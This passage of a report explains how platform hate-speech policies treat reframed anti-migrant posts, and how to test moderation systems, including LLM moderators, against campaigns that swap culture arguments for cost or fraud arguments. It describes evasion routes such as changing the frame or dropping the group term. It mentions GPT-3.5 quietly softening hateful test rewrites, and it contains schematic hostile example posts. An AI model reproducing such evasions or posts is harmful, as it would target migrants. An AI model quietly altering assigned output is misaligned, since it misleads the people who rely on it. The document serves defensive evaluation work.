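A Meta reviewer can check a post against a list of fairly specific attacks, while a YouTube reviewer more often has to judge a video's purpose. YouTube may also penalise a creator who repeatedly abuses a protected group across several uploads, which matters because hostile narratives work by repetition.

Policies can differ even within one company. TikTok's *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* policy, for example, protects people on the basis of citizenship, immigration or refugee status, but covers only advertisements. TikTok's rules for ordinary users were due to change on 24 September 2026, according to a change log for its *Community Guidelines* (2026), so any label based on the earlier version needs checking. A test should give the platform, the policy and the date for every label.

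### The AI video of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted what appears to be an AI-generated video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. The fake councillor says she welcomes refugees even if they commit rape, because white people do too. The video appeared in an album with a real photograph of her at a protest against the far right. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), the album's caption also accused her of tax evasion, without evidence. At the time, protesters around the United Kingdom were claiming that housing asylum seekers in hotels endangered women, and the councillor had publicly rejected this.

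She and another user reported the post. Meta's systems did not prioritise their reports or their later appeals for human review. Meta's specialists assessed the video only after the Oversight Board selected the case, and they decided it could stay up.

Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company read the video as a claim about what some refugees do, not a generalisation that all or most of them are criminals, so Tier 1 didn't apply. Meta's ban on unwanted manipulated images protects private adults but not public figures. The company did not add a label saying that AI had produced the video because it thought the video was probably meant as comedy and unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter.

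On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board overruled Meta in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. A majority found that the video accused refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour, which made it a Tier 1 attack. A minority thought that the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, not all or most refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove.

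The Board treated deception as a separate question. If the video had not been hate speech, most members would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some would have used a milder label, and others would have removed it because the harm was so serious. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ruling is binding and that Meta had 60 days to respond to nine recommendations. The recommendations also covered a second video, which mocked a young Muslim campaigner.

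The case resembles the reframed posts discussed so far, because on a literal reading the video is friendly to refugees. The accusation is in the "even if" clause, and viewers have to infer that refugees are dangerous and that the people defending them are fools. The majority's decision depended on the kind of crime and on how many refugees the video accused, not on a hostile standpoint alone. If the fake councillor had excused benefit fraud instead of rape, the standpoint could have been much the same, but Tier 1 would not have covered the accusation.

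### How many refugees does "refugees" mean?

Meta and the Board had already disagreed about generalisations. In 2024 a German Facebook page posted an image with text telling people to stop coming to Germany and describing immigrants as specialists in gang rape. The text did not specify how many immigrants it meant.

Under Meta's internal guidance, reviewers apply Tier 1 if a post clearly refers to more than half of a group, for example by using the word "most", and leave the post up if this is unclear. Meta found the German post unclear. The Board's majority thought an accusation against "immigrants", without "some" or "too many", was plainly a generalisation. It asked Meta to reverse the presumption, so that users making such accusations would have to show they meant less than half of the group.

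Meta refused the change in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024). It argued that the change would probably restrict legitimate speech and could place an undue burden on users to explain themselves. It also confirmed that posts about "some" or "lots of" a group stay up even if they contain a Tier 1 attack.

Under Meta's approach, a test item that accuses "refugees" of violent crime has an uncertain label, and changing its frame won't make the label clearer. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing "most [group]" in every version of each intended violation and "some [group]" in the permitted controls. They could test unqualified generalisations separately and report the results under both Meta's presumption and the Board's.

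The same decision shows that one word can determine whether a post breaks the rules. Its other case was a meme by Confederation, the Polish party that campaigned against "Ukrainization". The meme opposed the European Union's migration pact and used a Polish word for Black people that the majority considered a slur. Removing the word would have left the post's opposition to immigration just as clear, but the majority noted that Meta's policies would then have permitted it.

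### Four posts about cost and fraud

Most of the reframed posts in this debate concern money, where the boundaries of the rules are especially hard to see. The table applies the published rules to four schematic posts. The results are interpretations of the rules, not decisions by either company.

| Post | Meta, if [group] is a nationality or religion | Meta, if [group] is "migrants" or "refugees" | YouTube |
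|---|---|---|---|
| Housing support for [group] costs the town too much | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| A false figure for the share of [group] who claim benefits | usually permitted | usually permitted | depends on whether it promotes hatred |
| [group] are fraudsters | violation (Tier 2) | permitted | probably a violation |
| [group] should be kept out because they cost too much | violation on a plain reading (Tier 2) | permitted | depends on purpose and context |

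The claim about housing support is permitted because it targets a policy, even if its figures are wrong or its author privately dislikes [group]. Adding an attack on the people would break the rules, and adding a demand might. Meta counts denying people economic entitlements as a form of exclusion, so a proposal to abolish a housing scheme is less likely to break the rules than a proposal to bar one nationality from housing support that everyone else can get.

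The falsity of the figure usually doesn't decide whether the post breaks the rules. A claim that most of [group] receive benefits contains none of the attacks on Meta's list, because claiming a benefit is neither dishonest nor a crime. Falsity matters under Meta's separate misinformation policy, but there the company removes false claims only if they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and an invented benefits statistic will rarely do either. What the figure counts is more important. If the post claims that 80% of [group] obtained their benefits by lying, it alleges dishonesty, and Meta forbids alleging that of a nationality or a religion.

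Whether the generalisation that [group] are fraudsters breaks Meta's rules depends on how the post identifies the group. Meta would treat the claim under Tier 2, because it alleges dishonesty and non-violent crime. That tier prohibits such an attack on Ukrainians but not on refugees. "Ukrainian refugees" is a harder case because it combines a national origin with an immigration status, and it is unclear from the published policy which one the attack would be based on. The distinction matters much less on YouTube, which fully protects both characteristics. A reviewer there would ask whether the post promotes hatred through a stereotype, and a flat statement that a whole group are fraudsters probably does.

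The call to exclude [group] is the post closest to frame substitution, because it states its conclusion. Meta's ban on calls for exclusion doesn't mention the reasons behind them, so a complaint about cost shouldn't exempt a call to expel people of one nationality. But Meta also observes that people call for exclusion when discussing political topics such as immigration. It intends its policies to allow for this, but doesn't explain how reviewers should reconcile that with the ban. A proposal to issue fewer visas to citizens of a certain country sounds like immigration policy, whereas a demand that the town's shops turn them away does not. The published rules give little guidance on the cases in between, including the demand that [group] leave the town.

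YouTube's policy is less explicit on this point. It mentions allegations that one group is superior when they are used to justify excluding another, but an argument about cost need not allege superiority. A moderator would have to rely on the general ban on inciting hatred and consider whether the post was part of a debate over government action.

A typical moderation policy therefore covers statements that a protected group are fraudsters and many calls to exclude such a group, but not criticism of what a government policy costs. False statistics usually fall under misinformation rules, which set a high bar for removal. Leaving up the housing post from the start, which scored 0.62, was an error only if the rules protected [group] against that kind of post. If the post was about "refugees", Meta's current rules allow it.

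### Should reframed versions count as equal violations?

The argument for treating these posts equally is that a family whose neighbours want them gone is no better off when the stated reason is the town's budget. If a platform removes the demand when the stated reason is religion but leaves it up when the reason is cost, the platform regulates the quality of the argument more than the hostility, and a campaign can comply by changing its stated reason.

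The Board's majority in the 2025 cases gave a further argument, although it concerned a slur and an accusation of rape, not cost. The majority argued that repeated attacks can contribute to discrimination and violence even if no single post incites anything, and pointed to rising crime against migrants in Germany and the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom. It added that platforms work in real time with incomplete information, and would act too late if they waited until violence was imminent. This argument fits hostile narratives well. If the harm comes from repeatedly hearing that [group] do not belong, changing the reason may even help the narrative spread by reaching people whom the old reason did not persuade.

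At least one argument against removal applies to every frame. The Board's minority thought that removal was justified only if a post was likely to incite imminent violence, discrimination or hostility, and that cumulative harm was too elastic a concept to show that any particular post caused harm. It gave particular weight to voters' access to the views of parties and candidates during an election. This doesn't justify treating the reframed version more leniently, because a platform applying the minority's standard would also leave up much of the religious version. The two versions would still be treated equally, and a moderation test would contain fewer violations.

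Two other objections do apply specifically to reframed posts. The first is that readers have to supply the conclusion themselves, and they may supply different ones. If a post states only that [group] use up money meant for residents, one reader might conclude that the group should leave and another that the town needs a larger grant. Meta, the Board's majority and its minority each understood the councillor video differently, even after studying a single short clip. A moderator with a few seconds per post, or an LLM, would be guessing at the author's intentions. The second objection is that it would be hard to warn users in advance about a rule against hostile conclusions that they never state. The Board applies a principle from human rights law that rules on speech must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to them.

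The other objection is that claims about cost and crime may be true. Evidence can settle how much a town spends on housing, and people need to be able to argue about the answer. If platforms had removed every claim that Ukrainians were living off the Czech state, fewer people would have had reason to look at the figures the government gave in reply. The Board's minority made a similar point about the German post, which gave the address of a parliamentary article on why immigrants might be over-represented in crime statistics. The majority replied that the post showed only the article's title, with none of its nuance.

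Truth is a weaker defence when a post moves from stating a fact to making a forbidden demand. A housing scheme may be expensive, but that doesn't make everyone of one nationality a fraudster or exempt a call for their expulsion from a rule against such calls. The Board took a similar approach to both 2025 posts, arguing that the people who wrote them could have joined the political debate without the slur or the degrading generalisation. Warnings may help people do this. Meta told the Board that, over 12 weeks in 2023, users who were warned that a post might break the rules deleted it more than 20% of the time.

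The case for treating both versions equally is strong when they state the same forbidden conclusion, and weak when they only imply it. Comments that are hostile in tone but make no direct attack fall in between. The Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a video of the French politician Éric Zemmour discussing demographic change in Europe and Africa, because he did not directly attack people on the basis of a protected characteristic. It still asked Meta to explain publicly how it distinguishes discussion of immigration from harmful speech, including hateful conspiracy theories. Removing such posts for an implied standpoint would require a different policy, so researchers who count them as missed violations are criticising the rules rather than their enforcement.

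### Which swaps change the label

A swap preserves the label if both versions break the policy or neither does. Researchers can't determine this from the standpoint alone. They also have to check how the post identifies the group, how much of the group it refers to, what it accuses the group of or demands, and whether an exception applies. The following pairs illustrate the check under Meta's rules.

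| Change between versions | Same label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A demand that a town expel people of one nationality, first over religion, then over cost | yes, on a plain reading | the ban on exclusion does not depend on the reason |
| An accusation against most people of one nationality, first of violent crime, then of fraud | yes | Tier 1 covers one and Tier 2 the other |
| An accusation against most refugees, first of violent crime, then of fraud | no | refugees have protection only under Tier 1 |
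| A demand to expel a nationality becomes a demand to expel "migrants" | no | the new group term has weaker protection |
| An accusation of rape against "most refugees" becomes one against "some refugees" | no | Tier 1 exempts attacks on less than half of a group |
| A demand to exclude [group] over cost becomes criticism of a policy's cost | no | the post no longer attacks people |

Under Meta's policy, switching an accusation between violent crime and fraud changes the label when the target is refugees, but not when it is a nationality. A classifier that flagged the violent-crime accusation against refugees and ignored the fraud accusation would have followed that policy exactly. On YouTube, where refugees have full protection, ignoring the fraud accusation would probably count as a miss.

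When a demand to expel a nationality becomes a demand to expel "migrants", the frame stays the same and only the group term changes. Researchers could easily mistake the drop in score for a weakness in the classifier, when the classifier might have learned from correct decisions. They could also make the opposite mistake. If a post calls a nationality "the new arrivals" and the thread makes the meaning obvious, the original label may still apply, provided moderators can see the thread.

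The safest way to build a matched set is to change the reason while keeping the group's description, the quantifier and the stated demand the same. Versions that no longer break the rules can still serve as permitted controls. Posts that only imply their conclusion belong in a separate category, because human annotators may disagree on their labels.

### How the wording of a policy changes an LLM's verdict

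An LLM moderator works from a written policy, so the policy's wording can affect its verdicts. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested this in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* by building definitions from interchangeable parts. They collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Their basic definition covered content with malevolent intentions towards a group or individual, motivated by characteristics attributed to the group. They could then add details, such as a list of characteristics, the possible consequences of hate speech, exceptions, or a statement that hate speech can be implicit.

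They gave these definitions to three small open models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL, and asked them to classify posts as hateful or not hateful without any worked examples (zero-shot prompting). They used 3,901 posts from each of three datasets, and about 68% of the posts were hateful. The table gives results for one dataset, HateCheck, which consists of artificial posts designed to probe specific weaknesses. The scores are macro-F1, on a scale where 100 is perfect. F1 combines recall with the share of a system's positive verdicts that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it over the hateful and non-hateful classes.

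| Model | No definition | Basic definition | Extended definition, with characteristics, consequences and implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Mistral | 78.6 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 75.4 |

The extended definition helped Mistral and Flan-T5 but made Llama-3 considerably worse. Llama-3's high score without any definition may be misleading, since Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck had leaked into its training data. Longer definitions weren't reliably better. The wording of a definition also affected scores. On a dataset of real social media posts, Llama-3 scored 70.7 with the basic definition and 74.2 with the dataset's own, although both contained the same elements.

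For reframed posts, the changes in each type of error are more useful than the overall scores. Adding any definition made Llama-3 miss fewer hateful posts but wrongly flag more of the others. With Mistral, a clause about implicit hate reduced errors on a group of difficult hateful posts from 18.8% to 15.7%. A clause about exceptions, which explained that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, reduced errors on misleading but permitted posts from 34.8% to 23.3%, but raised errors on the difficult hateful posts to 29.2%. A platform that adds an exception to protect political argument could therefore miss more disguised hostility, even if the exception doesn't mention such posts.

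Some errors persisted through every change of wording. Llama-3, the best performer on HateCheck, misclassified about 94% of the posts that quoted or described hate speech to oppose it. Melis and colleagues took this as a sign that the models still relied on particular words or sentence structures.

The study did not vary frames, and its models are small and old by 2026 standards, so these effects may differ in size in the systems platforms now use. Its results are still a good reason to keep the policy text identical across every version of a matched set. Researchers should also label the posts under that same policy. Otherwise, an LLM given the study's basic definition could reasonably flag a post that calls refugees fraudsters, and a test labelled under Meta's rules would count that as a false alarm.

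## Building and scoring a test across frames

Suppose a platform wants to know whether its moderation system would still catch demands to expel [group] if a campaign switched its argument from culture to fraud. A fair test needs posts that share a conclusion and differ in one respect at a time. In a collection of a few hundred recent hostile posts, the fraud posts would also differ from the culture posts in length, tone and target, any of which could explain a lower score. Building such a test takes six steps.

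1. Choose the standpoints and the frames. Each standpoint should be one that the platform's policy forbids on any ground, such as a demand to expel everyone of one nationality.
2. Collect real posts that argue for each standpoint in each frame, or write matched sets.
3. Add permitted controls in every frame.
4. Have people label every item under the platform's policy, without seeing the system's verdict.
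5. Run the system on every item, with the same policy text, threshold and settings throughout.
6. Compare recall and false alarm rates across frames, then compare the versions within each matched set.

Testers should finish labeling the posts before they run the system. If they already know which posts it missed, they may be tempted to label those posts as permitted. They should also settle the list of frames in advance, since a tester who tries ten frames and reports only the worst will exaggerate the problem.

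### The policy frames scheme

Political scientists already have a list of frames to choose from. *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) divides political writing into 15 categories that should fit almost any issue. The right-hand column of the table gives some of its examples and coding rules for immigration.

| Category | What it covers | Immigration examples |
|---|---|---|
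| Economics | costs, benefits and other money matters | effects on jobs and public spending |
| Capacity and resources | whether there is enough of something | crowded schools, housing shortages |
| Morality and ethics | religious or secular duty | appeals to conscience over separated families |
| Fairness and equality | how laws and rewards fall on different groups | discrimination against immigrants |
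| Legality, constitutionality and jurisdiction | rights, courts and who may decide | asylum, visas, legal status |
| Crime and punishment | broken rules and their consequences | unlawful border crossings, deportation |
| Security and defence | threats and how to prevent them | border patrols, terrorism |
| Health and safety | illness, injury and physical safety | refugees, housing for immigrants, disease |
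| Quality of life | effects on everyday life and well-being | receiving or losing benefits |
| Cultural identity | customs, values and traditions | language, demographic change |
| Public sentiment | what the public thinks | polls, protests |
| Political factors | parties, elections and lobbying | deals over a reform bill |
| Policy description, prescription and evaluation | what the rules are and whether they work | reform proposals |
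| External regulation and reputation | relations between states or countries | a foreign president's criticism of a border bill |
| Other | anything else | |

A text can belong to several categories, so coders also choose a primary frame, the one a reader is most likely to remember. They record tone separately by asking whether a staunch supporter or a staunch opponent of the policy would be happier to see the text published. A frame test similarly needs to separate the grounds a post gives from its conclusion. But tone can't replace the policy label, because a post in favour of tighter border controls counts as "anti" even though most hate policies allow it.

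The scheme has no category for fraud. Immigrants receiving benefits come under quality of life, and law-breaking comes under crime and punishment, so a claim that [group] cheat the welfare office could go in either. The housing post is also hard to place, because its complaint about money suggests economics or capacity, but the codebook puts housing for immigrants under health and safety. Testers who care about culture, cost, crime and fraud should write short definitions of those four and also record the general category, so that others can compare results. Narrower definitions leave more posts out. Of the tweets that Mendelsohn and colleagues coded, 84% had at least one general policy frame, but only 51% had an immigration-specific one.

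Coders will disagree about some posts however good the definitions are. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, applied the scheme to thousands of American news articles and showed how two people coded the same newspaper editorial. Both marked the same passages as economic, but one coded the opening paragraph as policy and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues keep such disagreements in their data as evidence that audiences read the same text differently. In a matched set, these disagreements are mostly a nuisance, and a tester should rewrite or drop a version if coders can't agree on its main frame.

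Another worry is that the scheme was developed on American news. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) had a Brazilian and a Portuguese annotator apply it to 300 Brazilian articles on politics and the economy. After discussing difficult cases, the two reached an agreement of 0.78 on the primary frame, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the American corpus never exceeded 0.70. Some of the improvement came from the annotators' tendency to fall back on broad categories such as economics. They used six categories fewer than 20 times each and never used cultural identity. The absence of cultural identity probably reflects the choice of articles, since that frame was tied to immigration and gun control in the American corpus, and it doesn't show that Brazilians leave culture out of arguments about immigrants.

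Local knowledge also affected the coding. In one article, the Portuguese annotator thought *bolsas* meant the stock exchange rather than scholarships, so she coded the article as economic. Her Brazilian colleague knew that access to scholarships was a national issue and coded the article as policy. Someone testing moderation in Bulgaria or Poland should expect similar errors and replace the codebook's American examples with local ones before coding begins.

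Software isn't yet a good substitute for these coders. Daffara and colleagues trained a classifier that chose the right primary frame for 67% of American articles but only 53% of Brazilian ones. GPT-4o, given the guidelines but no training examples, was right on 59% of the Brazilian articles. Newer models may well do better, but a tester who sorts posts by frame automatically should check a sample by hand.

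### Real posts, templates and rewrites

Real posts show how people argue, with their local references, odd spelling and half-finished thoughts, but they give the tester little control. Among posts about Ukrainian refugees, those about fraud may come mostly from party politicians, and those about culture from anonymous accounts with a different style. The search terms also shape the sample, as they did in the studies of posts about Ukrainians.

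Templates offer far more control. The best-known example is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite based on a review of research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Each template is a sentence with a gap for the group, which the researchers filled with each of seven groups in turn. The suite has 3,728 short texts in 29 functional tests, each aimed at one ability, such as recognising hate phrased as a question. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain texts that resemble hate but aren't hateful, such as a sentence that quotes abuse to condemn it.

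HateCheck can't test frame substitution. None of its 29 tests varies the reason for the hostility or removes the group term, and its texts average about nine words, too few for most arguments about public money. But its template method can be used for this if the template keeps the demand and the group fixed and leaves a blank for the reason. The method also works in other languages, with some rewriting. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits the tests on reclaimed slurs and on innocent words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

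Large language models can turn a crude hostile statement into a longer, more natural argument, and Su and colleagues used them this way for SoftHateBench. The method is quick, but the rewrites need checking. For *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) used one model to draft more than 10,000 test posts and GPT-3.5 to polish them. An expert checked 800 of the posts and found that 93.5% were fluent but only 76.25% had the right label. In 29.3% of cases, GPT-3.5 had tried to turn a hateful post into a harmless one.

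Scores can also depend on which model wrote the test texts. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on hand-labelled texts about 34 groups, generated by six language models. Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, had an F1 of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4. One reason was GPT-4's greater use of profanity, which appeared in 53% of its non-hateful texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged many of these texts.

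If one model wrote the culture versions and another wrote the fraud versions, a difference like this would look like an effect of the frame. The same problem arises when a tester compares human-written originals with machine rewrites. The same model should therefore produce every version, including the one in the original frame, with the same instructions.

| Source of items | Realism | Control | Likely artefacts |
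|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | high | low | search terms shape the sample; frame, author and tone vary together |
| Templates | low | high | short, repetitive sentences |
| Model-written rewrites | moderate | moderate | the writing model's style; softened hostility |

The sources work best together because matched sets, written by people or by a model with human correction, can isolate the effect of a frame, and a smaller collection of real posts can then show whether the system has similar trouble with what campaigners write. If a gap appears in the matched sets but not in the real posts, the tester should first check whether it comes from how the matched sets were written.

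### Controls and labels

A system that flags every post has perfect recall, so a test without permitted posts is of little use. When Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on Perspective in December 2020, Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones. SiftNinja, another commercial service, classified only 9.0% of the hateful texts correctly but 86.6% of the non-hateful ones.

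Each frame needs its own controls, written in its vocabulary. A control for the cost frame might discuss the cost of housing [group] and call for a larger budget. A control for the fraud frame might report one person's conviction for a false benefits claim, or ask for stricter checks on all claimants. The controls should name [group] as often as the violations do, because otherwise a system could tell them apart by counting group terms.

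People then label the violations and controls together. In HateCheck, five annotators labeled each text and agreed almost perfectly (0.93). The researchers removed the 22 texts for which fewer than four annotators supported the intended label. They also removed every other text made from the same templates, to keep the groups evenly represented. A frame test needs an equivalent rule that removes a whole set from the matched comparison if too few annotators support the intended label for any one of its versions.

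The drawback of such strictness is that it leaves only clear cases. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour for this reason. Reframed hostility produces many disputed posts, so testers should report results on these separately instead of discarding them. It also helps if each labeller sees only one version from a set, because someone who has just read the culture version of an argument may read its conclusion into a vaguer fraud version that doesn't contain it.

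An LLM judge could label thousands of items in an afternoon, but it shouldn't be the only labeller. Wang and Song (2026) ran four LLMs on HateCheck in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. All four were wrong on the same 26 texts, 9.5 times the roughly 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. Most of these texts abused an individual or an unprotected group. HateCheck counts such abuse as non-hateful, but all four models labelled it as hate.

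A judge that shares a moderator's mistakes will mark them as correct answers. A panel of judges may not help, because the majority can be wrong in the same way. A platform tests its moderator against its own policy, so labels based on a model's broader definition of hate would be wrong for that purpose, even if the models were right about those 26 texts and HateCheck defines hate too narrowly. A judge can still flag items for people to recheck, provided that people decide the labels.

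### Leaving a frame out of training

A classifier may score well on fraud posts only because its training data contained many of them. The held-out frame test estimates how well it would handle a frame that its developers hadn't anticipated. The developers remove all fraud posts from the training data, both hostile and permitted, including those that combine fraud with another frame, such as posts that called Roma welfare cheats while attacking their way of life. They then train the classifier on the remaining posts and test it on fraud posts. They repeat this for each of the other frames.

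The result should be compared with that of a second classifier, trained on an equally large set that includes fraud posts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the classifier trained without fraud posts catches 55% of the hostile ones. If the second classifier catches 80%, the missing examples explain most of the posts the first one missed. If it catches only 58%, fraud posts are simply hard for this kind of model, and adding more of them to the training set would do little. The developers must also choose the threshold without looking at any fraud posts, because otherwise the fraud frame is no longer held out.

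The closest published precedent is the benchmark by Calabrese and colleagues, which holds out parts of posts instead of frames. Its tests pair new targets with familiar insults, familiar targets with new insults, and new targets with new insults. They are designed to catch models that have learned fixed combinations, such as treating a comparison to terrorists as derogatory only when the post is about Muslims. A frame test can likewise pair a new frame with a familiar group, a familiar frame with a new group, and a new frame with a new group.

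Holding out a frame from training is more informative than an ordinary test on another dataset. *PersonaHate* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, says that hate speech detectors commonly do well on one dataset and poorly on others. But two datasets usually differ in their sources, labels and definitions as well as their frames, so a drop in the score has many possible causes.

The test has two limits. A language model's pretraining data will already include text about benefit fraud, so the frame is new only to its moderation training. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial service, so they can't hold a frame out of its training data. If an LLM moderator relies on worked examples in its instructions, they can at least leave the frame out of those examples.

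### Separating the frame from the group term

When a campaign changes its framing from culture to fraud, it may also stop naming the group. A tester who compares a culture post about [group] with a fraud post about "the new arrivals" can't tell which change caused a drop in recall. The tester can separate the two effects by writing every argument in both frames, with and without the group term, which makes four versions. The recall figures below are invented.

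| | With group term | Without group term |
|---|---|---|
| Culture frame | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Fraud frame | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Removing the group term from the culture version lowers recall by 0.15, and changing the frame while keeping the term lowers it by 0.10. If the two losses added up, making both changes would lower recall by 0.25, from 0.90 to 0.65. Recall actually falls to 0.55, a loss of 0.35. The extra 0.10 is the interaction, which appears only when both changes occur together. The system may be able to recognise hostility from either cultural vocabulary or a group term, and fail when it has neither. A test with only the 0.90 and 0.55 versions would have measured the full loss, but not how much came from each change and how much from the interaction.

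The interaction needs careful interpretation, partly because it depends on the scale. Removing the term multiplies the miss rate by 2.5 (from 0.10 to 0.25), and changing the frame doubles it. If these effects multiplied, the combined miss rate would be 0.50, slightly worse than the actual 0.45. Simple differences in miss rate are usually more useful to a platform because they translate directly into numbers of missed posts.

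The interaction is also harder to measure than the recalls. If each of the four figures came from a separate sample of 200 posts, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about −0.01 to 0.21. Matched sets usually narrow this interval. Testers can estimate it by repeatedly drawing whole sets at random from their data and recalculating the interaction each time, as Wang and Song did with whole templates.

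The group under attack must stay the same throughout this comparison, because changing it can alter a model's verdict. Wang and Song tested four LLMs on HateCheck, and each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) above 0.95. Yet changing only the group in a sentence altered one model's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates. Two of the models were clearly more likely to miss a hateful statement about women than the same statement about another group, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

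Another separate factor is whether the targets have an identity marker that campaigns usually attack. A tester could, for example, write the same four versions about Syrian refugees and then about Ukrainian refugees, and compare the patterns. Two groups aren't enough to show that the marker caused a difference, because a classifier may treat Syrians and Ukrainians differently for many other reasons. Testing several groups with such a marker and several without would give better evidence.

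### Scoring 200 matched sets

Suppose the recalls in the table came from 200 matched sets. The system catches 180 of the culture versions that name the group and 110 of the fraud versions that don't. The difference of 70 is a net figure, because the system catches 76 arguments only in the culture version and 6 only in the fraud version.

| | Fraud version without term: caught | Fraud version without term: missed | Total |
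|---|---|---|---|
| Culture version with term: caught | 104 | 76 | 180 |
| Culture version with term: missed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The flip rate is the share of arguments the system caught before the change but misses after it. Here it is 76 ÷ 180, or 42%, so a campaign that made both changes would get about two in five of those arguments past the system.

McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be chance. It ignores the 118 sets in which the verdict stayed the same. If the changes made no real difference, the other 82 sets should split about evenly between losses and gains. The test measures how far they depart from an even split:

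(lost − gained)² ÷ (lost + gained) = (76 − 6)² ÷ (76 + 6) = 4,900 ÷ 82 ≈ 59.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 59.8 is very strong evidence of a real difference. It does not show which change was responsible, so the tester should repeat the calculation for pairs that differ only in frame or only in group term. Mendelsohn and colleagues used the same test to compare different classifiers on the same tweets.

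The flip rate adds little to the system's overall miss rate on the fraud versions. The system misses 45% of all the fraud versions, so it would lose 45% of the 180 even if its success on one version had nothing to do with its success on the other. The observed 42% is close to that. Wang and Song found the same with real pairs of texts, where the share of pairs that a model got entirely right was within 0.008 of the share expected from its two separate accuracies. They found it more useful to check whether errors occurred together within pairs.

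Their measure of excess error is convenient when a test has more than two frames. For each matched set, the tester takes the error on one frame (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch) and subtracts the average error on the other frames, then averages the differences across all sets. If a system missed 45% of the fraud versions and an average of 20% of the other versions, the excess error for fraud would be 25 percentage points.

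Testers can also compare a moderator's explanations within a matched set. In 22 of the 30 templates where one of Wang and Song's models missed hateful statements about women, its explanation treated the hostility as a personal matter, although it had described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. A tester could look for a similar shift between frames, such as a moderator that explains the culture version as a call for exclusion and the fraud version as comment on welfare policy. An explanation may not reveal how the model reached its verdict, but a consistent shift would suggest which policy wording to test next.

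### What a lower threshold costs

The platform could respond to the poor recall on fraud by lowering its threshold. Suppose this raises recall on fraud posts without a group term from 0.55 to 0.80, and the false alarm rate on permitted posts from 5% to 20%. In a test with 200 violations and 200 controls, the system would catch 160 violations instead of 110 and wrongly flag 40 controls instead of 10. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the policy, would fall from 92% to 80%, which many platforms might accept.

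Ordinary traffic contains far more permitted posts. If 200 of 10,000 posts about benefit fraud are violations, the results are much worse.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 200 | 110 | 160 |
| Permitted posts flagged, out of 9,800 | 490 | 1,960 |
| All flagged posts | 600 | 2,120 |
| Precision | 18.3% | 7.5% |

The lower threshold catches 50 more violations but wrongly flags 1,470 more permitted posts, or about 29 for each extra violation caught. That might be tolerable if a flag only sends the post to a reviewer and the platform has enough reviewers. It would be very hard to defend if a flag removes the post, since most of the people affected would be having an ordinary argument about welfare.

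The example shows why a tester should report precision at a realistic share of violations and state the share it assumes. Recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on that share, so they're better for comparing frames. To compare two systems, the tester can set each system's threshold to produce the same false alarm rate on the controls, say 5%, and then compare recall. Otherwise the system with the lower threshold may look more robust only because it flags more of everything. Companies that buy moderation services may need help setting thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on this.

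### How the results can mislead

Differences in length between frames are easy to overlook. A writer can state a cultural complaint in ten words but may need forty to describe an alleged fraud, and a classifier may give the longer post a lower score because the hostile demand makes up less of it. It helps to match the word counts and to add a longer version of the cultural complaint, padded with neutral detail, to test whether length alone lowers recall.

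Differences in politeness can also distort the results. Arguments about public spending tend to sound calmer than complaints about customs, and a language model asked to rewrite a post may make it more courteous unprompted. The moderation system might then miss the fraud version because the insults are gone, not because the frame has changed. Each version should therefore contain the same number of insults and state its demand equally bluntly. A tester who wants to study politeness can vary it separately, as with the group term.

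A rewrite can also lose its hostility altogether, for instance if the demand to expel [group] becomes a worry about the budget. The system is then right to leave the post up, and a tester who still counts it as a violation inflates the miss rate. Bad labels could account for much of an apparent frame effect if the error rate is similar to the one Calabrese and colleagues found in their machine-written posts. People should therefore label the finished rewrites as well as the originals.

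Unmatched controls distort the false alarm rate. One of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful texts about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of that gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences that were identical for all seven groups, the model's excess false alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. A frame test would have the same problem if its culture controls were harmless posts about festivals and its fraud controls were angry posts about a court case. The system would seem to overreact to fraud because the fraud controls were harder.

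Publishing a test can spoil it too, because its items may end up in the training data of later models. Melis and colleagues suspected this had happened with HateCheck and Llama-3. Testers can publish their method and a sample of items while keeping some matched sets private. Even then, a good score shows only that a system lacks the particular weakness tested, as Röttger and colleagues warn about their own suite. A system that handles the culture, cost, crime and fraud frames equally well might still fail on overcrowding.

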